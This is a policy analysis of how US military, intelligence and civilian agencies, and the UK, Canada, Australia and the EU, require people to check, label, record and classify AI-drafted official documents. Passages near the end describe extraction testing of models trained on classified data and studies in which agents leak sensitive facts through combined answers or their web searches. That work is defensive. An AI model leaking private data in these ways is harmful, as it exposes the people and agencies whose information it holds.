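As of early December 2026, the Defense Department does not appear to have published a broader rule on checking model drafts. Its January AI strategy prioritized speed and called for an "AI first" force. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the policy branch of the department's AI office still "plans to develop new or adjust existing AI policy". Officials there were testing uses of AI against current policy to find gaps.

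The new rules that did appear in the autumn cover other matters. Procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In October the department's contracting policy office told acquisition leaders how to apply President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality when they buy AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). That guidance is about which models to buy, so a contracting officer who has to check a model's draft needs other rules, such as the Army's for acquisition documents.

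The Navy Department, where Rathbun had urged caution, was by now promoting the tools. In early spring its chief information officer's staff issued a memo, described in AFCEA's *U.S. Navy*, on speeding up adoption and on free training. By June the department had made GenAI.mil its standard service for generative AI with controlled information, according to *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026).

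Staffing may partly explain the gap. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). But more staff might not have produced a rule on checking drafts. Officials told GAO that the job of the department's Responsible AI Division was to speed up adoption by building trust in AI through testing and monitoring, which is different from telling an action officer how to check a letter.

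### Responsibility without a method

Set side by side, the texts are clearer about who is responsible than about what that person has to do.

| Text | Who acts | What they check | When | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy memo in Federal News Network, September 2023 | Users, with leaders accountable | Facts, sources, intellectual property | Not reported | Not reported |
| Interim guidance in DefenseScoop, October 2023 | All personnel | All outputs | Not reported | Label encouraged |
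| U.S. Army, June 2024 | The user | All outputs | Before use | Label recommended |
| Ministry of Defence, November 2024 | The user, for low-risk office tools | The output | Not specified | Statement of AI use, except for low-risk office tools |
| U.S. Marine Corps, December 2024 | The user | All outputs | Before use | Label required |
| Department of Defense, public affairs, July 2025 | Staff named in a plan | Attribution and sources, as applicable | Before release | Notice, metadata |
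| U.S. Army, records, August 2025 | System owners | Which exchanges are records | Not specified | Saved prompts and outputs |
| Marine Corps, January 2026 | All personnel | Any output | Before official use | None in the order itself |

A critic could fairly object that such rules assign blame without defining a method of checking. Taken literally, "all outputs" means every claim, which came to six hours' work for the ten-page barracks report in the earlier example. If the officer checks the costs and commitments and samples the rest, the rules give no way to tell whether that counts as verifying. The question will probably come up only after somebody finds an error, when it is easy to argue that the officer should have checked that claim.

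A service-wide memo is brief partly because it has to cover letters, images, computer code and packing lists, and a checklist that suits one would be useless for another. The services also told commands to set up their own governance, which leaves room for more detailed rules. That helps the action officer only if the command has actually written such rules, and the public affairs instruction is the only text here that requires a component to do so before staff start using the tool.

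In December 2024, Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda (2024) proposed in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* that authors disclose their use of AI, certify that a human has verified the generated text, and cite each generated passage. Authors who cannot find an outside source for a passage should leave it out. That rule would work for most official writing. Under it, the officer with the barracks letter would either find a source for the unexplained "material shortages" or remove the claim. Spelling checkers and search engines would be exempt, because the writer still makes the decision or goes to a separate source.

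DeLaCerda wanted certification "by a human" instead of "by the author", because the person who signs a military document often did not draft it. That wording fits how offices work, but it would let a document go out without naming anyone who could explain how it was checked. Citing every passage would also take time and would not show what the draft had left out.

DeLaCerda cites a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers using generative AI to certify that a human checked the language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The judge specifies what to check the draft against, which none of the general military texts does. A command could write a similar rule for its own letters, naming the contract file and the current regulation as the sources to check, without waiting for the department.

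## What civilian guidance asks, in the United States and elsewhere

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) asked every US federal agency to set terms for the acceptable use of generative AI within 270 days. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and agencies usually cite his memo by its number, M-25-21. The Energy Department approved its policy on 29 December 2025, the last of the 270 days, and the Interior Department signed one seven weeks later.

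Like the military texts, these policies make the user responsible for the result. They give more detail on what to check, and M-25-21 includes a test for deciding when an ordinary check is not enough.

### Who checks, and for what

Under the Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), users bear "ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy, completeness and appropriateness of any output they rely on. They must check it in a way "commensurate with the risks and intended use", and the department lists three checks:

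- fact-checking, which covers factual accuracy and logical coherence;
- contextual assessment, which means confirming that the text is relevant and suits its purpose;
- "adverse effect mitigation", which means looking for fabrications, especially in content that influences decisions or perceptions.

The third check largely repeats the first, since a user who has verified every fact has already found the fabrications. Users are responsible for completeness, but none of the three checks would reveal an omission. The list also doesn't include opening the sources that a draft cites. A separate instruction to consider when the model's training data ends could help users catch a repealed rule.

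In *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, Jay McMaster, the Interior Department's chief AI officer, makes human oversight and review "required practice" for all output that staff put into official documents. This requirement appears in an appendix. The main text offers best practices for catching fabrications, some more reliable than others. One is to ask the model which references it used, but the model can invent those too. Another is to compare the answer with independent sources, which works if someone reads them.

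McMaster puts the drafting of memos, reports and summaries in a category of mostly "routine and low-risk" uses. The label describes the activity of drafting, but readers can easily misapply it to the document. Drafting a memo that recommends closing a dam may be as routine as drafting one that announces a car park closure, but an error in the dam memo could do more harm.

The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, provides the most useful list of checks. Its *Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Federal Workforce* advises staff to review all generated material, "including sources cited", to see whether it is valid, accurate, complete and safe. It advises them to compare summaries with the original documents and make sure that each is complete and that the model has added nothing from elsewhere. For letters, web pages and other communications,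 staff should check the facts with subject matter experts. Neither the Energy nor the Interior policy tells users to have anyone else check an ordinary draft.

The personnel office issued this advice in April 2024 because President Biden's 2023 order on AI required it, according to Government Executive's *Feds need to be careful when tapping generative AI for work* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the advice was still online the following month. The repeal did not address what agencies had already done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The advice consists of recommendations, however, and refers employees to their own agency's policy first. An Energy Department employee who does only the department's three checks and doesn't open the cited sources has therefore broken no rule.

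### What makes a use "high-impact"

M-25-21 reserves its heavier duties for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to jobs, housing, credit and government programmes; health and safety; and critical infrastructure.

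The memo also lists 15 groups of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit, assessing foreign nationals who seek entry, and setting the terms of federal employment. An official can rebut the presumption but must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. Drafting is not on the list. The nearest entry is translation, which is included when the response is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision.

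For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before launch and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Afterwards the agency monitors the system, trains the people who operate it, and collects feedback from users and the public. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document all this or stop using the system.

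The memo covers human oversight only briefly. It requires oversight to be "suitable for high-impact use cases", but Vought did not define "suitable". Most of the other duties also concern the system as a whole. Meeting them would show whether a tool tends to get benefit cases right, but would give the reviewer of a single decision letter little guidance on what to open and compare.

Most ordinary drafting therefore falls outside the high-impact rules. The barracks letter, for example, tells a member of Congress about a delay and does not determine anyone's rights. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact duties.

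It is less clear whether the high-impact rules apply when a draft leads to a decision. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the personnel office's director, Scott Kupor, tries to settle this for recruitment. The office considers a model draft of a job description or announcement to be normally outside the rules, because the responsible official reviews, revises and adopts it. The official's own judgement then justifies the final text. If the official adopts the draft "without substantive, documented review", the draft supplies the justification instead, and the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

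Kupor applied the same reasoning to summaries of job applications. The deciding official has to look at the whole application, justify the decision from it, and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. When an official's written reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the model's, the official has not made an independent decision.

This is the most concrete standard of review in the US civilian texts. An auditor can later compare the official's reasons with the model's and see whether the official added anything. The standard also gives agencies a practical reason to review properly, because skipping the review triggers the testing, the impact assessment and the other requirements.

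M-25-21 warns that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Kupor's reading appears to conflict with this, but Kupor argues that oversight alone exempts nothing and that the test is whether the official had independent reasons. That seems a fair reading, but it is hard to apply because an agency has to classify a use before it starts, while the quality of review varies between documents and usually declines when the office is busy. Under the personnel office's model paperwork, the agency reconsiders its classification if audits show that the reviews are not working, so this safeguard depends on the audits being done.

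The memo covers only hiring. It gives the personnel office's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and is not an OMB ruling. It also confirms that M-25-21 prevails wherever the two conflict. The government was therefore still working from the April 2025 text of M-25-21 in August 2026, and no later amendment appears to have changed it.

### The power to waive the rules

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of M-25-21's minimum practices, but only if a written assessment of the particular system shows that following the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary of it.

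The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive took effect in September 2026, and the department released it quietly in October. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the chief AI officer may now waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule. He told Wilkinson that a waiver can last indefinitely, and that the officer can grant one without telling lawmakers or the public and without a separate check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff.

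A waiver must still be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center considers that condition too weak, because a capable official could write a justification that gets around it. The condition probably does preserve OMB's procedure for high-impact uses, since M-25-21 is government-wide policy, but ordinary drafting has no such protection. The critics were worried about surveillance, but the power is general, so the officer could also waive any duty in the directive to check drafts, for example in an office with a backlog. According to Bowman, the department would not have to tell anyone outside it.

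### Labels and records

The Energy Department requires a label on "direct outputs" that have a legal or binding effect, and otherwise only "strongly favors" transparency. It does not define "direct output", so if a model drafts a penalty notice and a lawyer rewrites two paragraphs, officials could reasonably disagree about whether the notice needs a label. On a narrow reading, the requirement covers only text that nobody has edited, which ought to be rare in a binding document.

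McMaster's rule is broader and easier to follow. Official content that a model generated or "significantly influenced" should carry a line stating that staff drafted it with a tool's help and giving the tool's name, the month and the year. The rule also covers content for internal deliberation, so a coordinating office, as well as the public, can see from the line that staff used a tool. The date is useful because suppliers change their models. But the suggested wording includes nothing about review.

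Evidence that someone checked a draft may not survive in the files either. In August 2026 the US National Archives explained which AI materials agencies have to keep, Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using a model does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt is likely to become one if the agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes. Preliminary drafts and rough notes that nobody circulated are usually not records. Agencies may also destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next version.

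An official who generates a letter, corrects four errors and sends the clean version for signature can usually delete the first draft if nobody else saw it. The record of those errors is then lost. Offices have always treated rough drafts this way, and keeping every chat would overwhelm the archives. But an office that wants to measure its error rate, or prove later that a review took place, has to decide in advance to keep the material. Interior recommends keeping records of AI use as a best practice. In hiring, Kupor's standard makes some documentation necessary, because an undocumented review cannot keep a use out of the high-impact category.

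### Britain, Canada and Australia

The UK government published its AI Playbook in February 2025 for teams that buy and build AI as well as for individual users. One of its ten principles is meaningful human control at the right stages, which includes having people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Where nobody can read each answer before it goes out, as with a public chatbot, teams have to exercise control at other stages, such as by testing the tool before launch. This is sensible for a service, but it is of very little help to an official who has to check a draft.

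Canada's Treasury Board, which sets management rules for federal departments, asks public servants to take responsibility for generated content, make sure it is factual and lawful, and identify content that a model produced. A separate Canadian directive covers automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. It grades their likely impact on four levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The four levels let a department ask for somewhat more review in an intermediate case, whereas M-25-21 only separates high-impact uses from all others.

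Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises staff to assess output critically and to be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions. A signer can apply that test in a minute. An officer fails it if, when asked why the repairs were late, they can only answer that the draft gave material shortages as the reason.

### Review in place of a label in the European Union

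Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. It is also not required where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

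The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July and postponed some of the Act's other obligations. Under Article 50, the law gave extra time only to suppliers of existing systems, who had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. An agency that generated a text in July and published it in August had to comply.

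The duty covers public bodies, and public administration counts as a subject of public interest. The duty would apply to a web page explaining new rules for a benefit, but not to a letter to one citizen or a memo on an internal network, because the agency has not published either.

In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defined the human review required for the exception. One or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must carry out a "deliberate examination of the substance", which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting grammar, giving cursory approval, having another AI system review the text, or merely having an editorial policy does not count. The exception lapses if somebody uses AI to make substantive changes after the sign-off. The Pentagon similarly bars an action officer from altering a cleared draft without returning to the lawyer.

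Many officials who "verify the output" would not have reviewed it by this definition. The definition covers both who the reviewer is and what the reviewer does, and it rules out the shortcuts that a busy office is most likely to take. But the Commission did not require the reviewer to look for omissions or to keep a record of the claims checked, although an organisation that relies on the exception should expect to have to show that it complied. In one of the Commission's examples, a public official approves AI-generated safety warnings before release. The Commission does not specify what the official looked at, and an agency could easily take the example to mean that a signature is enough.

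The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But breaching the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more, and up to €750,000 for the EU's own institutions.

The exception also changes what a label means. The line about AI on an Interior Department report shows that a model helped, whether or not anyone checked the result. A label on a European agency's web page suggests that nobody reviewed the text well enough for the agency to omit the label, and a page without one may still have been written by a model. Even if an agency wants to be open about AI, it has a reason to hesitate over labelling its text if it is proud of its reviewing, because readers may take the label as an admission that the review was inadequate.

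The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry's targeting software is therefore outside the Act, but Article 50(4) could well apply if the ministry uses a general office tool to write a public notice about flood relief.

The American and European texts differ most in what triggers more review.

| Text | Who reviews | What they check | What triggers more review | What they disclose |
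|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | The user | Facts, logic, context, fabrications | Risk and intended use; high-impact use | Label on direct outputs with legal or binding effect |
| McMaster, for Interior | A person, normally the user | Accuracy and bias | High-impact use | Tool and date on official content |
| Office of Personnel Management, for all staff | The employee, with experts for communications | Sources, accuracy, completeness, safety, bias | The type of task | Whatever the agency requires |
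| Vought, M-25-21 | Trained operators, and an independent reviewer of the impact assessment | Mainly the system's performance and effects | Output is a principal basis for a serious decision | Public summaries of waivers and of rebutted presumptions |
| Kupor, for hiring | The official who adopts the draft | The underlying record and the governing standards | Adoption without documented review | Written notice to the chief AI officer |
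| European Commission | People with relevant knowledge | Substance, with facts as a minimum | Publication on a matter of public interest | Label, unless someone reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

### A routine letter and a binding notice

Can a reviewer act on the phrase "commensurate with the risks"? Suppose an Energy Department office uses a model to draft two documents. One is a letter to a homeowner who asked about an insulation grant. It contains three checkable facts: when applications open, who qualifies, and where to apply. The other is a notice that ends a small company's grant and orders the company to repay $40,000 within 30 days. It contains 12 checkable facts, including the amount, the clause the company broke, the legal authority for the demand, and the deadline for an appeal.

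The policy works fairly well for the letter. It requires fact-checking at any level of risk, so the reviewer checks the three facts against the programme's web page. This takes nine minutes, at the three minutes per claim assumed for the barracks report. The risk is greater than the word "routine" suggests, because a homeowner who gets the wrong date may miss the grant.

Under the policy, the notice needs more review, and it also needs a label if the text is a direct output. The policy's wording ranks the two documents by risk but does not specify how much review is enough. "More" could mean checking all 12 facts, asking a lawyer to read the legal authority, or having a second person repeat the work.

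Equal effort does not make the two documents equally safe, either. The barracks report uses invented rates in which 2% of claims are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. At those rates, after one review of the same kind, the letter has a 1.2% chance of going out with an error and the notice has a 4.7% chance, because it contains more claims. To bring the notice down to about 1%, the office would need a second reviewer who misses errors independently of the first. That would take another 36 minutes, which is little compared with the work of an appeal over a wrong deadline.

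The other rules add little. If an official read the grant file, decided to end the grant and used the model only to write up the decision, the model's output was not a principal basis for the decision, so M-25-21's extra duties do not apply. They probably would apply if the model had also concluded that the company broke its terms. Kupor's reasoning would cover a notice that an official adopted without a documented review, but Kupor wrote only about hiring. The EU's duty would not apply to the notice even if a European agency had sent it, because a notice to one company is not published. A document can therefore require a company to pay $40,000 without meeting any trigger except the Energy Department's own general phrase and, perhaps, its label.

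Like the service-wide military memos, a department-wide policy covers too many kinds of document to set one list of checks. The weakness of basing the checks on risk is that the user rates the risk and can save time by rating it low.

The office that sends such notices could write down the checks for each type of document instead of leaving that judgement to the individual user. For the letter, the drafter would compare the date, conditions and address with the programme page. For the notice, a grants officer would compare every figure with the award file, a lawyer would read the legal authority and appeal deadline, and both would sign for what they had checked.

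## How the sensitivity of a document changes its review

The repayment notice needed more checking than the insulation letter because a mistake in it would do more harm. Neither document was secret, but many defence and intelligence documents are, and people use "sensitive" to mean either secret or likely to do harm if wrong. A document's secrecy depends on how much harm it would do if the wrong people read it, and its consequence depends on how much harm would follow if the right people acted on a mistake in it. A public warning to boil tap water is not secret, but leaving out one street could make people ill. The seating plan for a dinner of undercover officers might well be Secret, though a mistake in the seating would do little harm.

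### What secrecy adds and what consequence adds

One would expect a document's secrecy to determine mainly who may check a draft and which sources they may check it against, and to add reviewers for markings and release. The seriousness of the document's possible consequences should determine how closely reviewers check the content. The written rules mostly follow this pattern without making it explicit.

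ISOO's March 2026 notice on AI advises agencies to consult their chief information officer, chief information security officer, CUI programme manager, and classification and IT staff before allowing classified information or CUI on an AI system. These people can tell whether a network is safe or a marking is right, but they would not know whether a draft is correct to say that a barracks contractor received an extension. In September, ISOO (2026) listed what every agency's CUI programme must contain, including training, safeguards proportionate to the information's sensitivity, a procedure for challenging CUI status, and a self-inspection at least once a year. Agencies must mark CUI accurately, but the list does not cover the accuracy of the marked text.

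Rules based on consequences hardly mention secrecy. In M-25-21, OMB based its high-impact test on how a decision affects people. The framework accompanying the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) also identified high-impact uses by their risks, in this case to national security, human rights and federal staff, and required risk assessments and monitoring for them.

*Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025), a paper for government-funded research centres, comes closest to separating a document's sensitivity from the consequences of an error in it. It ties expert involvement to "task risk", and recommends running models on an organisation's own computers when the data is sensitive or proprietary. But it recommends the same for "mission-critical" data, a category that concerns consequences.

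More secret documents often have higher stakes, because classified papers tend to inform military decisions. Secrecy also adds one check that requires close reading, since a reviewer must understand a paragraph to give it the correct classification marking.

Secrecy can also weaken the other checks. In the ten-page barracks report example, a second independent reviewer cut the chance of a surviving error from 38% to about 9%. But if only one person with the right clearance knows the subject, the office cannot add a second reviewer. That person may also be unable to phone the contractor or search the web for a figure.

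### How Directive 505 classifies a model's output

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has the most detailed public rules on marking what a model writes. Its Intelligence Community Directive *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to AI that those agencies develop, buy or use. The directive exempts a tool that an agency's parent department supplies, if the tool is not used for intelligence purposes and does not run on an intelligence network. For example, it does not apply when a Defense Intelligence Agency clerk drafts a parking notice on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department tool.

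For AI that it does cover, the process has five steps.

1. An original classification authority decides how to classify the AI, its contents, its outputs and its processes. The authority may record this in a security classification guide, which lists the facts about a programme that are classified and their levels. Other staff apply those decisions.
2. The agency's chief AI officer decides whether the AI, once "exposed" to classified data, could plausibly disclose or reproduce it.
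3. If it does, its output takes the highest classification level and the most restrictive control markings of all that data. Staff may mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance warrants it.
4. If it does not, staff mark the output like comparable work that people produced without AI.
5. The AI must run on technology approved for the data it handles, the data it might reveal, and whatever the AI's own capabilities give away.

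Suppose an agency trains a model further on two collections. One holds Top Secret reports that the agency may share with Britain, and the other holds Secret reports that no foreigner may see. An analyst then asks the model to shorten an unclassified invitation to a visiting British officer. By default, the shortened invitation is Top Secret and closed to foreigners, a combination that neither collection carried. To send it, the analyst has to find guidance that justifies a lower marking.

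ODNI did not define "exposed", though much depends on its meaning. If an analyst pastes a Secret paragraph into a model that keeps nothing after the session, the model's settings stay the same and the next user cannot get the paragraph out of it. If the agency trains the model on the paragraph, the settings change, and the model may reproduce parts of it for anyone. It is harder to decide whether a model with access to a classified library has been exposed, because its settings never change but its search may retrieve any document in the library. ODNI asked the intelligence community's chief AI officer to develop guidelines for the decision and to resolve disagreements between agencies.

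Testing cannot completely settle whether a model can reveal classified text. If testers make 300 independent attempts to extract it and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%. That is little reassurance to an agency that handles thousands of requests a day. A cautious chief AI officer will probably assume that the model can reveal classified text, which protects the data but means that reviewers have to argue many harmless documents down from Top Secret. If they don't, fewer people can read or check the documents. Overclassification was a problem long before language models. Lauren Harper calls it "rampant" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, and argues that it deprives the public and lawmakers of insight into what the government does.

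Good records would make it easier to justify a lower marking. ODNI requires agencies to keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". A retrieval system can log which passages it gave the model, but there is no comparable log of what the model learned in training.

None of the five steps concerns whether the output is true. ODNI deals with that separately, by holding staff accountable for their analysis and by requiring impact assessments and risk management. The last two requirements relied on President Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It gave officials until 3 September to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems that follows M-25-21 where appropriate. The intelligence agencies must then update their own rules.

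ODNI does not appear to have published a revised Directive 505. The existing directive's marking rules are based on the classification system and still work, but its rules on risk refer to a framework that the President has withdrawn. It is therefore easier for an analyst to find out how to mark a model draft than how thoroughly to check it.

### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that no single fact reveals and that meets the standard for classification. This is called classification by compilation, and ODNI requires agencies to consider it when they classify a model's output.

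For example, a contract notice might give the dates when a barracks will be empty, a base newsletter might announce a farewell picnic for families, and a supply request might ask for cold-weather clothing for 300 people. Each document is harmless on its own, but a reader with all three can work out roughly when 300 soldiers will leave and that they are going somewhere cold.

A reviewer cannot find such combinations of facts by checking one sentence at a time. A report with 120 facts contains 7,140 pairs and 280,840 groups of three, which is too many to check. Instead, a reviewer who knows what the unit is trying to hide has to list what an adversary would want to know and check whether the draft as a whole reveals it.

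Models make compilation more likely because they combine sources easily. An action officer who writes by hand opens a few files and has some idea why each one matters. A model with a search tool can draw on dozens of files in seconds, including files that no single officer would have opened together. If the reviewer then traces every sentence to an unclassified source, each marking will look right even though the combined document may be classified.

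Researchers have reproduced this effect with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) used synthetic scenarios in which several agents each held information that was harmless by itself. Someone who already knew some of the facts and questioned all the agents could infer a sensitive one, even when each agent had its own privacy safeguards. Filtering each answer separately would therefore not solve the problem.

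Fact-checking can leak information too. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examined agents that answer questions using both private company files and the web. In the study, an adversary sees only the agent's web searches, in order, and tries to infer what the private files contain. If an officer asks an agent to verify an internal draft online, the agent's searches could reveal the draft's contents in the same way. Neither study used government documents, so they show how such leaks happen but not how often they would happen in a government office.

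### One repair, four documents

Suppose the contractor now expects to finish the barracks on 1 June, and 300 soldiers will move back in. Four documents mention the date. The first is an internal note to the base's housing staff. The second is an acquisition plan for the remaining work, which quotes the contractor's confidential costs and so contains CUI. The third is a public statement for soldiers' families. The fourth is an Army intelligence analyst's Secret assessment of what a foreign government could learn about the unit from the repairs.

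| Document | Permitted system | Who may review it | Added checks | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal unclassified note | GenAI.mil | Any colleague who knows the repairs | None | The drafter or the section head |
| Acquisition plan with CUI | GenAI.mil, or another system approved for CUI | Staff whose work gives them a lawful reason to see the costs | CUI markings, with a date or event that ends them; costs and legal authority | The official whom the office's procedures name |
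| Public statement | GenAI.mil | Any colleague, then public affairs and release staff | Sources and attribution; what the statement reveals alongside facts already public | The official with authority to release it |
| Secret assessment | A model on a network approved for Secret | People with a Secret clearance and a need to know | Paragraph markings; Directive 505's steps; compilation | The head of the issuing office |

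The note is unclassified, but nobody has approved it for release, so it should not be entered into a public chatbot. The same applies to the public statement until the release staff have cleared it.

ISOO's wording causes some difficulty for the acquisition plan. Its March notice prohibits entering CUI into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or otherwise connected to environments without the right accreditation. Read literally, this might exclude GenAI.mil, which runs suppliers' models and can link to Google Search, though ISOO probably did not intend that. The notice also describes "asymmetric" systems, which take in outside information but do not pass on what users enter, and notes that they are common in regulated settings. It does not state that such a system may handle CUI, so an office has to rely on the platform's own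 authorisation.

An analyst writing a Secret assessment has fewer options. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) promised to give its staff models "at all classification levels". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight companies are part of the May agreements to put AI on the department's classified networks. Until one of those models is available on the analyst's network, the analyst has to write the assessment without one or use a system that the agency runs itself.

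For all four documents, the reviewer needs to compare the date with the contractor's latest schedule. For the note, this takes a minute or two, and if the date is wrong, the housing staff will probably notice and ask. Families may give notice on a flat because of the public statement, so a careful reviewer would also phone the engineers to ask whether 1 June is realistic. An error in the acquisition plan could leave the department paying for a month of work it doesn't need.

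The analyst may not find the schedule on the Secret network. In that case, someone has to transfer a copy, or the analyst has to look it up on another computer and note the result. Because this is inconvenient, the analyst is the most likely of the four reviewers to skip the check. The public statement needs the most thorough check of the date, although it contains no secrets.

The Secret assessment must identify both its signer and the person who applied its derivative markings, so investigators know whom to ask if a marking is wrong. None of the four documents similarly identifies the person who checked its facts.

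### Running the model on the office's own computers

A local model runs on computers that the office or its agency controls, so no text goes to an outside company. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) gives the simplest argument for using one, which is that an organisation that sends a document to a cloud service to find out whether it is sensitive has already exposed it. Reviewers face this problem with every new draft, because nobody knows for certain which systems may handle it until someone has marked it.

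If an official uploads a sensitive file to a public AI service, the mistake is hard to undo. An interviewee told ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, that nobody can fully verify afterwards whether the provider kept or reused the file.

Local models can already do some of this work. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, used one to find sentences that the US government may withhold from a freedom of information release because they record internal deliberations. They chose Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that runs on consumer hardware, because sending uncleared documents to an outside cloud service is often "legally or politically untenable". They compared eight ways of instructing the model, and the best had it reason step by step and gave it worked examples based on errors. With those instructions, the model beat earlier classifiers on recall,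 the share of protected sentences it found, and on F2, a score that gives recall more weight than precision. That weighting suits the task because releasing a protected sentence to the public is worse than having a reviewer spend a little time on a false alarm.

Maiya's toolkit, OnPrem.LLM, can search, summarise and classify documents on machines with no outside connection, and shows the source passages along with its answers. Maiya still recommends using the cloud where the rules permit it. GenAI.mil already provides an approved service for CUI, so a defence office has less reason to run its own.

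Running a model locally protects the text but doesn't make it correct. A model small enough to run on an office computer will probably make more mistakes in a long draft than the leading commercial models. If it raised the share of wrong claims in the barracks report from 2% to 4%, the chance that an error survives one review would rise from 38% to 62%. An office that chooses a weaker model for secrecy should therefore plan for more checking. The marking problem also remains. If an agency trains a local model on classified reports, Directive 505's question of whether it could reveal or recreate them still applies.

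### A pilot to automate the markings

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI in the classification process, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The department will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools for classifying information and managing it afterwards. Feinberg put the Air Force's top civilian official in charge and wants a first small-scale deployment within six months.

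If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. The public accounts of the memo do not make clear whether Feinberg meant a searchable record of what authorised officials have decided or software that makes the decisions. A record would mostly help reviewers, who could look up a marking in one place, while software that makes the decisions would take over a judgement that the executive order reserves for specially empowered officials.

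In late August, the Air Force asked companies to submit ideas within a week. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, it wanted a system to cover the whole life of classified information, because manual classification slows data sharing between forces. The Air Force also named Battering Ram in the request, a tool that digitizes paper classification guides. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, explained the need for it in AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*. People who write the guides usually cannot compare them with others, because most are on paper. Some guides are so ambiguous that the same document could be judged unclassified or Top Secret. Beauchamp wanted a database that sets out the conditions for each classification level.

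That would help even if no model ever marked a document. A reviewer cannot check a marking against a guide that permits two answers.

By law, officials must review classified documents after 25 years, and experienced staff now do this page by page. Lawrence reported that the Air Force blamed this process for high error rates, frequent overclassification and outdated documentation, but the coverage includes no figure for the errors. The reported backlog is roughly 140 million paper pages. Assuming two minutes a page for illustration, reviewing it would take about 4.7 million hours, or a year's work for around 2,600 people.

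Public tests suggest that software could help with this work but should not do it alone. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton trained several models to assign classification levels to declassified government documents. DeBERTa did best on the Top Secret documents, but its recall was just over 70%, so it would give nearly 300 of every 1,000 too low a level. Gelbard and Hamilton warn that they had little training data and that the original human markings may be wrong. DeBERTa is also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so ACME may do considerably better. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which models it would use.

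High scores in such tests can also mislead. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) explains that old documents often contain their own markings in the text. A model can learn to spot the printed word "SECRET" without learning anything about what makes a document secret, and will then fail on a document without markings, such as a new draft. Good results on the paper backlog would therefore not show that ACME can mark new drafts.

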